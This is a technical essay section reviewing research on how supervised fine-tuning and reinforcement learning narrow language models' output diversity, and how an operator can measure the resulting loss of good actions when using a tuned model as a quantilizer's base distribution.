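Training has helped on this prompt, nearly doubling the good mass g and making the bad answers about a hundred times rarer. The damage occurs on other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose the new preference carries over in full to a similar prompt on which the demonstrated answer is wrong and only the other four are good. On that prompt, g falls from 0.4 to 0.0041, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 goes from always picking a good answer to picking one 41% of the time.

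If the demonstrations showed all five good answers equally often, training would move the probability of each towards 0.2, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. But this takes several demonstrations per prompt, and many instruction datasets have only one. Even five demonstrations, drawn at random from the five good answers, would include only 3.4 different answers on average. Li and colleagues consider the problem less serious in pretraining, where the dataset is far larger and more varied.

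SFT can narrow a model's output even when every answer is equally good. In *TS2*, Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026) asked for a single-digit number 100 times and averaged the next-token probabilities. The pretrained model's probability was spread over many candidates, whereas after ordinary SFT nearly all of it was on one digit. This is only one prompt, but *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) found narrower output after SFT across multiple models and benchmarks.

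Training a model for longer makes it more overconfident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared models after one epoch (one pass through the training data) with the same models at the end of SFT. By the end, the average token log-probability had risen for most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved.

### More training, fewer problems solved

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) measured how supervised fine-tuning affects repeated sampling. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

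| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single-sample accuracy rose with every epoch, but the failure rate with about 4,000 samples more than doubled, from 17.5% to 37%. The failure rate of a model with 70 billion parameters rose similarly, from 15.8% to 34.1%.

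On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest outside the training data, the smaller model's pass@4k fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,000 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 98% of the time. This makes the high early score weak evidence of mathematical ability, and much of the fall may have happened because the model began to repeat the same guesses. An operator with a perfect checker would still lose correct answers this way, but lucky guesses are much less useful when the scorer makes mistakes.

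To measure confidence, the researchers generated each answer by taking the most probable token at every step, then computed the probability of the whole answer. These probabilities rose steadily across the test set over the four epochs, but by the end only a small portion of the high-probability answers were correct. When such a model gives a wrong answer high probability, sampling again mostly returns the same answer.

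Easy training problems contributed most to the decline. The researchers calculated how a training step on unseen problems of each difficulty would change a test loss based on pass@256. Early in the first epoch, problems of every difficulty lowered this loss. Near the end of the epoch, the second-easiest level no longer lowered it and the easiest raised it. A developer who wants a wide base distribution could therefore stop training early or drop the examples that the model already gets right.

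### How much probability the top answer should have

Three lemmas in the paper link overconfidence to poor pass@N. The first is that pass@N on a single problem always rises when pass@1 does, so the two can conflict only across several problems, as they do for the even and uneven bases in the previous section.

The other two lemmas give an upper and a lower bound on how much probability the model should put on its top answer to maximize pass@N. They assume that higher-ranked answers are right at least as often as lower-ranked ones, which was approximately true of the model trained on MATH. Both bounds fall as N grows, so the best model for many samples has to spread its probability instead of putting it all on its top answer, which is best for a single sample.

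Suppose a model's first choice is right half the time, and its second and third choices are each right a quarter of the time. If the goal is to sample the right answer at least once, the best probability for the first choice is 1 with one sample, 0.6 with two and 0.37 with ten. With ten samples, this split finds the right answer 98% of the time. Probabilities that match the true chances (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25) find it 97% of the time, but a model that puts 0.95 on its first choice and 0.025 on each of the others finds it only 61% of the time. In this example, overconfidence causes nearly all the loss, and a well-calibrated model would gain little by spreading its probability more evenly.

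### A loss that limits confidence

Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), the modified loss that Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose, rewards the model for producing the demonstrated answer at least once in N samples. If p is that answer's probability, the loss is −log(1 − (1 − p)^N). Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 256, F is 0.88 when p is 0.001, 0.58 when p is 1/256 and 0.03 when p is 0.02. Training therefore raises the probability of a rare answer almost as fast as cross-entropy would, but nearly stops raising it once the answer is likely to appear among the N samples.

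On MATH, the best N for the DCO loss was close to the number of samples drawn at test time. Cross-entropy training did poorly with many samples, and DCO with a large N did poorly with few.

The benefit was smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. After five epochs, cross-entropy reached 9.9% on pass@1 and 60.9% on pass@64, and an approximate form of DCO reached 7.8% and 64.3%. With cross-entropy, pass@64 had risen from 51.2% after the first epoch and barely changed after the third. The steep decline in the table above therefore seems to occur largely when the model answers directly. For an instruction-tuned model that reasons before answering, this milder result is probably more relevant. The approximate loss also relies on sampling to estimate p, and the researchers estimate that this takes about ten times as much computation as the training step itself.

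Another experiment trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to write formal proofs. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem on the MiniF2F benchmark, the model trained with cross-entropy proved 37.4% of the theorems, and the model trained with DCO on whole proofs proved 38.7%. Applying DCO's limit to each proof step gave 39.5% at the best setting. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different limits gave 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts. Most of the gain came from combining models that searched in different ways.

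DCO has a drawback for a quantilizer that these tests don't measure. It preserves coverage partly by giving up some of the reduction in harm that made the tuned model attractive. In the ten-answer example, the demonstrated answer starts at a probability of 0.1, where F is practically zero for N = 256. Training would therefore hardly change anything, and the five bad answers would keep half of the probability.

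### When fine-tuning makes a model more varied

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model, and that with enough data, SFT brings the model's variety to the level of the data's source.

The collision probability C measures variety as the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. It equals the sum of the squared response probabilities, so five equally likely answers have C = 0.2. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the C of the target, the distribution that the fine-tuning data come from. A ratio above 1 means the model's responses vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

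#### The decomposition

A fitted model depends partly on chance, such as which examples the dataset happened to include. Skobelev and colleagues therefore average over many independent fits. If p is the target distribution and b is the average fitted distribution minus p, then

average C of the model = C of the target + variance between fits + Σb² + 2Σp·b.

This comes from expanding the square of p + b and adding the variance. The variance and Σb² are never negative, so they can only add to repetition. The final term is negative when the average model gives too little probability to the answers that the target favors, and it can outweigh the other two.

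Both outcomes are possible with the ten answers above. Suppose the target is an even spread over the five good ones, with C = 0.2. A model that still spreads its probability evenly over all ten has zero variance, Σb² = 0.1 and a final term of −0.2. This gives C = 0.1 and R = 0.5, so the model is too varied. A model that memorizes one randomly chosen demonstration has b = 0 on average but a variance of 0.8, which gives C = 1 and R = 5. A model that reproduces the frequencies in n demonstrations has a variance of 0.8/n, so 50 demonstrations bring C down to 0.216. Training on one demonstration per prompt can therefore make a model very repetitive even when the demonstrators vary widely.

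The researchers checked the decomposition on two artificial languages with known probabilities, fitting 10,000 small models to each. Models that started from random parameters were too varied when trained on the least data and mostly too repetitive when trained on more. Models that started with their probability concentrated on a few common tokens were far too repetitive at first, with an average R of about 4.5 after training on 500 sequences.

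#### The bound

The gap between the model's C and the target's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, however the model was fitted. This follows because C is the average similarity of two responses, scored 1 if they are identical and 0 if not. Because the score is between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs, and the divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single responses. The same argument works for partial similarity scores between 0 and 1.

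If the KL divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. The bound is of little use for long responses, because a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, and the bound no longer limits the gap once the divergence reaches 1.

#### Surveys and programs

For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, each with at most four billion parameters, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt gave a demographic profile, a question and the answer options. The table shows the median R on the General Social Survey.

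| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest at any data size | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

With more than about 3,000 examples, the median R was within 10% of 1 for every model on all three surveys. The answers themselves also moved much closer to people's. The smaller Qwen model started with about the right spread, but fine-tuning on little data made it more than twice as repetitive as people. A small fine-tuning set can therefore narrow a model that a large one would leave with the right spread.

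The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models on CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. They measured how similar two programs were in structure, and compared the models on the same problems before and after fine-tuning. The median R fell from 1.035 to 0.971 for one Gemma model and from 1.637 to 0.974 for the other. It rose from 0.740 to 0.915 for one Qwen model and from 0.844 to 1.003 for the other. These ratios include every program that Python could parse, whether or not it solved the problem, so they do not measure how much probability the models gave to correct solutions.

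### What decides how narrow the base becomes

The two studies are compatible, because a model can have the right spread and still favor the wrong answers. A MATH problem has one right answer, so the target's C is 1 and no model can be too repetitive by this measure. As a model becomes certain of a wrong answer, its R approaches 1 while its chance of solving the problem falls toward zero. The KL divergence would reflect this, since it grows without limit as the right answer's probability approaches zero. The bound guarantees a similar spread when the divergence is small, but a similar spread does not limit the divergence.

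The data also differed. The General Social Survey supplied 4.7 million training examples for 376 questions, about 12,500 per question, and the tests used the same questions. The MATH training data had one answer per problem, each used four times, and the test used new problems. Ordinary instruction tuning is closer to the MATH experiment, both in the number of answers per prompt and in being tested on new prompts.

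Collision probability is also barely affected by the rare actions that a quantilizer may depend on. Suppose the target gives good actions a probability of 0.005, and the model gives them 0.00005 and scales everything else up slightly. R is then about 1.01 and the KL divergence only 0.018, so the fit looks excellent. Yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 now picks a good action 0.5% of the time instead of 50%.

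SFT moves a model towards the spread of its training data, so the result depends on how varied the demonstrations are and how well the model fits them on new prompts. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, changed only the demonstrations. From one pool of worked solutions, they selected 100,000 with varied reasoning steps and 100,000 with similar ones, and fine-tuned the same model on each set. They then drew eight answers to each of 64 mathematics problems. The share of problems with both right and wrong answers was 51.6% before fine-tuning, 54.7% after the varied set and 46.9% after the similar set. This fits the idea that the demonstrations determined whether the share rose or fell, but the two fine-tuned models differ by only five problems.

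Zhang and colleagues measured their larger effects after further reinforcement learning, which was the same for both models in each comparison. With the number of demonstrations fixed, training on solutions from twelve models instead of one raised pass@64 on new puzzles by about 18 points. When a single model had written every solution, choosing its more varied ones still raised average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points. A developer with only one trusted source therefore has a reason to keep its unusual solutions.

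Fitting the demonstrations more closely cannot add good actions that the demonstrators never take. If every administrator who wrote demonstrations for the server example cleared the package cache, a perfectly fitted model would have R = 1 and a KL divergence of zero, and would assign no probability to removing duplicate files. Its base harm would also be zero, but a quantilizer would have nothing better to select. For q = 0.01 to work reliably, the demonstrators must take a good action at least once in 100 responses to that kind of prompt. At that rate, a developer would have to read about 300 of their responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one good action.

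## Measuring whether good actions were lost or only errors removed

A fine-tuned model that gives nearly the same answer every time may have lost good actions, or it may only have stopped making mistakes. Its output becomes less varied either way, so a measure of variety can't show whether the model is suitable as a quantilizer's base. The operator needs to measure how the good mass g changed on each prompt, by sampling from the model before and after fine-tuning and checking which responses are good.

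### A procedure for comparing the two models

1. Choose a few hundred prompts from the intended use and write down what counts as a good response to each.
2. Sample the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on every prompt, and record the settings.
3. Estimate g on each prompt as the share of responses that are good. Where none is good, work out how large g could still be.
4. Plot pass@k for both models and find where the curves cross, if they do.
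5. Measure how varied the good responses are, leaving out the bad ones.
6. List the prompts on which only one of the two models gave a good response.

#### Prompts and settings

The prompts should come from the intended use because fine-tuning can raise g on the task it trains and lower it elsewhere. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model failed to follow formatting instructions. On one problem it found the right polynomial remainder but wrote it with a capital R when the prompt required lowercase. That response fails if another program has to read the answer, so the definition of "good" has to include every requirement of the real task.

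Evaluation settings can change a model's score as much as training does. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks. Single-attempt accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points with temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens, and by up to 8 with top-p, which cuts off the least likely tokens. Changing only the random seed gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and moving the same model to a different computer cluster shifted its score by up to 8%. For small benchmarks, the paper recommends at least ten seeds, a generous limit on response length, and an answer checker that recognizes equivalent expressions.

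They also recommend tuning the sampling settings separately for each model. For a quantilizer, these settings are part of the base distribution, because temperature and top-p change both g and the base harm h. The operator should therefore measure each model with the settings it would use in deployment. Instruction-tuned models also need their usual chat template, while some pretrained models do better without one. If a pretrained model fails only because the format is unfamiliar, fine-tuning will look more beneficial than it was.

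#### How many samples a small g requires

If none of n responses is good, the largest g consistent with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − g)^n = 0.05. This g is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Samples, none of them good | g could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% |

An operator planning to use q = 0.01 needs about 300 samples to show that g is below q on a prompt. For 200 prompts and two models, that is 120,000 responses. Most prompts need far fewer, since ten good responses among the first 100 are enough to show that g is well above 0.01.

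If the fine-tuned model gives no good responses to a prompt, that alone isn't evidence of a loss, because the pretrained model might have done no better. If g were the same for both models, each good response would be equally likely to come from either, so the chance that all k good responses came from the pretrained model would be about 2^−k. For five good responses to a single prompt, that chance is 3%, but among 500 prompts several such results could occur by luck. It takes at least 14 good responses, all from the pretrained model, to bring the expected number of false alarms among 500 prompts below 0.05.

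The checker also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly accepts one bad response in 1,000, it will report at least one success on about a quarter of the prompts the model cannot solve after 300 samples per prompt, and on nearly all of them after 8,192. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *The Invisible Leash?* and note that many benchmarks check only the final answer and ignore faulty reasoning. When a prompt has few successful responses, a person should read them.

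#### Where the pass@k curves cross

If c of the n responses to a prompt are good, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. This is the share of sets of k responses that contain at least one good response. Averaging it over prompts at each k gives one curve per model.

The trained model usually starts higher. If the curves cross at k = 50, the trained model is the better base for best-of-10 and the original for best-of-100. Wu and colleagues found that the curves crossed on a puzzle task called leg_counting. A model trained with reinforcement learning solved 28% of the puzzles in one attempt and 30% in 1,024 attempts. The original model solved 4% in one attempt and 40% in 1,024.

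For a true quantilizer, the operator can instead average min(1, g/q) over prompts, using the same estimates of g.

#### Lost and gained prompts

Wu and colleagues sort questions into four groups by whether both models solved them, only the trained model did, only the original did, or neither did. These groups show changes that totals can hide. In one comparison, each model solved 12 questions from a set, but they had only ten in common.

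Some turnover happens by chance. Suppose nothing has changed and g is 1/n on each of 100 prompts. Each model then finds a good response on about 63 of them, and about 23 prompts will look lost and another 23 gained. The evidence of a real loss is therefore the excess of lost prompts over gained ones. Sampling the pretrained model twice shows how much turnover to expect by chance. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes comparing the coverage lost and gained in one ordinary SFT run to tell, with little compute, whether a training method that protects coverage would help.

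For a lost prompt, the operator can also compare the probabilities that the two models give to a known good response. Wu and colleagues did this with solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. On the AIME 2024 questions that one model had lost during reinforcement learning, the average probability it gave to each token of the solutions fell from about 0.59 to 0.47. But the model also gave lower probabilities to solutions of questions that neither version could solve, so a lower probability doesn't by itself show that an answer was lost.

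### How much variety Olmo 3 lost

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 seven-billion-parameter checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a checkpoint from every training stage. They tested the checkpoints on 15 tasks, with 164 to 817 prompts per task, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt.

Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The score is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt, so a score near zero means that all 16 responses say much the same thing. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

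| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the training data. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning from only two teacher models, while the Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

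The Instruct lineage started from the Think model after its SFT, so this isn't a clean comparison of two datasets. The 38% is the diversity still missing after a second round of SFT, which restored a median of 40% of what the first round removed. The result still fits the idea that SFT moves a model towards the spread of its demonstrations, whether that increases or reduces the model's diversity.

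The researchers also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, to test whether that format caused the narrowing. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on six tasks with checkable answers, and diversity stayed low on most tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. However, their figures show that diversity clearly rose on the three summarization tasks, though the summaries were worse.

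### Less varied but more often right

The same SFT stage made the Think model much more accurate. The table covers the eight tasks for which the paper reports success within 16 attempts.

| Task | Diversity lost at SFT | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64% | 56% → 92% | 95% → 94–97% |
| MATH, algebra | 63% | 50% → 76% | 76% → 79% |
| MATH, geometry | 46% | 21% → 50% | 50% → 60% |
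| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 45% | 45% → 78% | 74% → 91% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 73% | 2% → 87% | 14% → 96% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 72% | 24% → 41% | 54% → 54% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 60% | 16% → 19% | 61% → 75% |
| TruthfulQA | 66% | 10% → 10% | 29% → 22% |

On GSM8K, accuracy (the average good mass) rose from 0.56 to 0.93 by the end of training, and g almost certainly rose on most questions. On five of the other tasks, the model became more likely to find a right answer in 16 attempts despite losing about half or more of its semantic diversity. The jump on HumanEval probably exaggerates the improvement. The pretrained model solved over half of the MBPP problems in 16 attempts, so it may have struggled mainly with HumanEval's format.

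A higher g is valuable because it lets the operator select less strictly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a quantilizer with a perfect scorer can use q = 0.9 instead of 0.5 and still always succeed. Its harm ceiling then falls from 2h to about 1.1h, even if fine-tuning hasn't changed h.

With q = 0.01, the same rise makes no difference, because only the prompts on which g has fallen below 0.01 matter. Sixteen samples cannot identify those prompts. The Olmo results are therefore good evidence for an instruction-tuned base when q is 0.1 or more, but they provide little evidence about much smaller values of q.

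On MBPP, the fine-tuned model led the pretrained model by 17 points with one attempt and by 1.4 with ten, and trailed it by 0.4 with 16. That last gap is only two problems out of 500, but between ten and 16 attempts the pretrained model's score rose more than twice as fast as the fine-tuned model's. With 100 attempts, the pretrained model would probably be clearly ahead.

#### When the favored answer is a misconception

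TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 10% during SFT, so the average g hardly changed. But in the Think lineage, the share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to 21.5% (about 57 of the 817 questions). In the Instruct lineage, that share was 24.0% after SFT. About the same total good mass was now on fewer questions.

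For the Think model after SFT, taking the most common of 16 answers scored 7.0%, worse than the 9.7% from taking a single answer. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converge on the misconception the question is meant to test.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the model's most common answer is usually right, so concentrating probability on it helps. An operator can estimate which case applies by comparing that answer with the correct one on each prompt. If the two often differ, the fine-tuned model needs much closer inspection.

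### How much of the narrowing was among correct answers

To separate lost variety from removed errors, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity for all 16 responses, then for only the correct ones where there were at least two. If fine-tuning only removes errors, diversity falls across all responses but not among the correct ones. They calculated that 83% of the diversity loss on IFEval remained among correct responses, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and under 10% on HumanEval.

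These shares are rough. The paper's published average scores imply about 95% for IFEval and 70% for mathematics. The HumanEval figure depends on the few problems the pretrained model solved in 16 attempts, about 23 of 164. The two models also answered different sets of prompts correctly, and the pretrained model's were probably easier. An operator can avoid this mismatch by comparing diversity only on prompts where both models gave at least two good responses.

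If tuning concentrates probability on fewer good answers to a prompt, g, the total probability of good actions, doesn't fall. This doesn't harm a quantilizer on that prompt if actions are either good or bad, but it can if some good actions are much better than others. For example, tuning might put 95% of the probability on an adequate plan and make an excellent one a hundred times rarer, while g stays at 0.96. The operator should then raise the standard for "good" until only the excellent plans pass, and measure g again.

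Losing alternative good actions can also hurt performance on similar prompts where the favored approach fails. Majority voting on GSM8K roughly indicates how similar the samples have become. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4 points. The Think model had much less room to improve, but it still got about 7% of questions wrong, and voting rarely corrected those errors.

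#### What embeddings miss

Rare actions have little effect on embedding distance, as with collision probability. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.005 and is completely unlike every other response, with a distance of 1 from each. It adds at most about 0.01 to a diversity score that averaged 0.32 for the pretrained Olmo model. A set of 16 samples would include it only 8% of the time.

Embeddings can also give similar vectors to texts with very different consequences, such as "delete the old logs" and "delete the old backups", which share most of their words and much of their meaning. They can also give different vectors to two phrasings of the same plan, which adds some measured diversity.

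Other diversity measures often give different results from embeddings. On a story-writing task, the final Think model's semantic diversity was less than half of the pretrained model's, while a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, semantic diversity fell by 78%, but a classifier that compares the claims in two texts found that the responses still contradicted each other more than they agreed. SFT reduced the diversity of correct MBPP programs by 70% when measured with text embeddings, but by 43% when measured by comparing the programs' structure.

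The effective number of different responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, but this measure uses the same embeddings, so it isn't independent confirmation. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures detect narrowing without showing which perspectives disappeared.

Uncertainty about individual tokens is no better as a substitute, because it can rise while uncertainty about the final answer falls. Wu and colleagues measured both in a model called ProRL before and after reinforcement learning. Average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

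### How much narrowing accuracy requires

A model becomes more accurate by moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, which usually makes its answers less varied. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) calculated how much variety a given accuracy allows. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play tic-tac-toe and three variants, for which a search program can find the optimal moves. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the study shows the effect of further supervised fine-tuning.

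They measure variety as entropy in bits. It is zero if the model always makes the same move and log2(m) if it chooses evenly among m moves. Suppose a position has n legal moves, of which k are optimal, and the model makes an optimal move with probability p. Entropy is highest if the model divides p evenly among the optimal moves and 1 − p evenly among the others, which gives

H_max = h₂(p) + p·log2(k) + (1 − p)·log2(n − k),

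where h₂(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice between an optimal and a non-optimal move.

In a position with seven legal moves, three of them optimal, a player who moves at random has an entropy of 2.81 bits. The maximum entropy at 90% accuracy is 2.10 bits, so a random player who becomes that accurate must lose at least 0.71 bits. A player who makes one particular optimal move 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly has only 0.73 bits. The additional loss of 1.37 bits wasn't needed to reach 90% accuracy. If only one move had been optimal, the maximum would also have been 0.73 bits, and all of the lost entropy would have been necessary for that accuracy.

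Sha and colleagues tested the model on 200 positions per game at several points in training, with eight samples per position. When the training data showed one optimal move per position, entropy fell sharply in the first few epochs, often before the model had become accurate, and ended well below the ceiling. Entropy stayed closer to the ceiling when the data showed every optimal move. Models trained this way were often less accurate than models trained on single moves when they answered directly. When they wrote out their reasoning, they were about as accurate on the training positions and clearly more varied.

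Part of the measured gap comes from using only eight samples. A player who chooses evenly among three moves has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but an estimate from eight samples would average about 1.4 bits. That shortfall of about 0.2 bits is too small to explain the results for models that almost always made the same move.

Changing the sampling settings after SFT did little to restore variety. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of whole games by 0.73 for the original model, but only by 0.09 for the model trained on single moves.

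The same formula works whenever an operator can sort responses into a fixed list of plans and mark the good ones. The server example has ten plans. If two are good and a model chooses a good one 90% of the time, the ceiling is 0.47 + 0.9·1 + 0.1·3 = 1.67 bits. A score far below that means the model mostly chooses one of the good plans, which is a reason to test prompts where that plan would be wrong.

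### Conflicting results on lost answers

The evidence seems to conflict on whether reinforcement learning (RL) after SFT makes a model lose answers. Dang and colleagues reported that pass@k can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. Hochlehnert and colleagues checked this finding by comparing four reasoning models with the models they came from, at k = 1, 5 and 10, and found no consistent collapse in pass@k.

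Three of the four models were trained with RL, with mixed results. DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points on the AMC 2023 contest with one attempt but lost 1.7 with ten. II-Thought gained 2.5 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt but lost 3.6 with ten. These two results are exceptions to the paper's claim that pass@k falls only when single-attempt accuracy also falls. They are very weak evidence of a collapse, though, because the contests have only 30 to 40 questions and each loss amounts to about one question.

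The fourth model, s1.1-7B, was trained with SFT only, and it improved at every k on all three contests. On AIME 2024 it gained 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten. It was trained from a model that was already instruction-tuned.

Ten attempts are too few to detect the losses that would affect a quantilizer with a small q. If g falls from 0.01 to zero on one of 30 questions, average pass@10 falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

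Wu and colleagues used much larger samples, up to 16,384 per question, and found that more questions went from solved to unsolved after RL than the reverse in all eight of their model comparisons.

| Model after RL | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
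| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 |

If RL had changed nothing, each question solved by only one of the two models would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. By that test, chance could easily explain the difference between losses and gains in the last three rows, but not in the first five. The losses are real but modest, at about 7% of previously solved questions for the two ProRL models and 1–3% for the other models in the first six rows.

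The two studies are compatible because they concern different numbers of samples. With ten attempts, the RL-trained models do about as well as their predecessors or better, but with thousands, most of them miss some answers that their predecessors could find. An operator can reasonably rely on the first result when using best-of-10, but should worry about the missing answers when planning to use q = 0.001.

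Neither result shows what SFT does to a pretrained model. The ProRL models, for example, started from a model already trained with SFT on another model's reasoning, so their losses came on top of any losses SFT had caused.

Wu and colleagues directly compared SFT with an RL algorithm called DAPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with each method on the same mathematics dataset, then drew 256 samples per question. The table gives the three largest of their six benchmarks.

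| Benchmark | SFT, gained | SFT, lost | RL, gained | RL, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

Across all six, SFT gained 101 questions and lost 50, a far larger difference than chance would produce if nothing had changed. On Minerva, RL scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

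This SFT run therefore widened coverage, whereas SFT on MATH without written reasoning had sharply reduced it. The models, data and response formats all differed, so an operator can't assume either outcome for a new model. Even the favorable run lost 50 questions. Correct answers to some of them will reappear in a second set of samples, and the operator has to decide whether the rest resemble the prompts that matter most.

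## Checking whether the model's likelihoods can be relied on

Counting good responses in a set of samples doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Neither does running a quantilizer, which ranks its samples without using their likelihoods. Some other methods do depend on the probabilities, as does one common argument for trusting the base distribution.

A likelihood is the model's probability of producing a particular response. Even when the operator computes it correctly, it can differ greatly from the probability that the response is correct, or that a trusted person would give it.

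| Use of probabilities | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|
| Drawing samples and ranking them | No likelihoods needed |
| Reweighting samples, KL penalties, density thresholds | The computed probability of each response under the settings in use |
| Arguing that h is small because trusted people rarely cause harm | The match between the model's frequencies and people's |

With reweighting, samples from one model can replace samples from another. If the first model gives a response 10% of the time and the second gives it 1% of the time, each copy sampled from the first gets a weight of one tenth. A density threshold rejects any response with a likelihood below a set minimum.

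An operator can test these computations on short responses. A response with a computed likelihood of 0.02 should appear about 200 times in 10,000 draws, give or take 30. A larger gap usually means that the software ignored the temperature, the truncation or the chat template. The test doesn't measure the quality of a response, so an operator who uses a density threshold also needs evidence that unlikely responses are worse.

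### Overconfidence and the harm bound

The proof that expected harm is at most h/q works for any distribution the operator samples from. The bound therefore holds even for an overconfident model, as long as h is the expected harm of sampling from that model directly.

Suppose trusted administrators delete the backups once in 10,000 requests, and the operator assumes that the model does the same. With q = 0.01, the operator will calculate that the quantilizer deletes them at most 1% of the time. If the model actually deletes them once in 1,000 requests, the theorem guarantees only a limit of 10%.

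Overconfidence makes harm rarer on prompts where the model's most likely action is safe, and more common where that action is harmful. It can therefore raise or lower h, so the operator has to measure h on the model itself.

Estimating h takes many samples when h is small. If each harmful response counts as a harm of 1, h is the probability of a harmful response. For the bound to keep the quantilizer's rate of harm below 1% with q = 0.01, h must be below 1 in 10,000. Showing that h is this low at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 samples with no harmful responses. The operator can spread these samples over many prompts, as long as the prompts are a fair sample of those the model will receive. Averaging over prompts is misleading for g but safe for h, because the bound is proportional to h on every prompt and therefore also holds for the averages.

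A test with one response per prompt can miss nearly all of the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These requests asked for harm outright, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary prompts.

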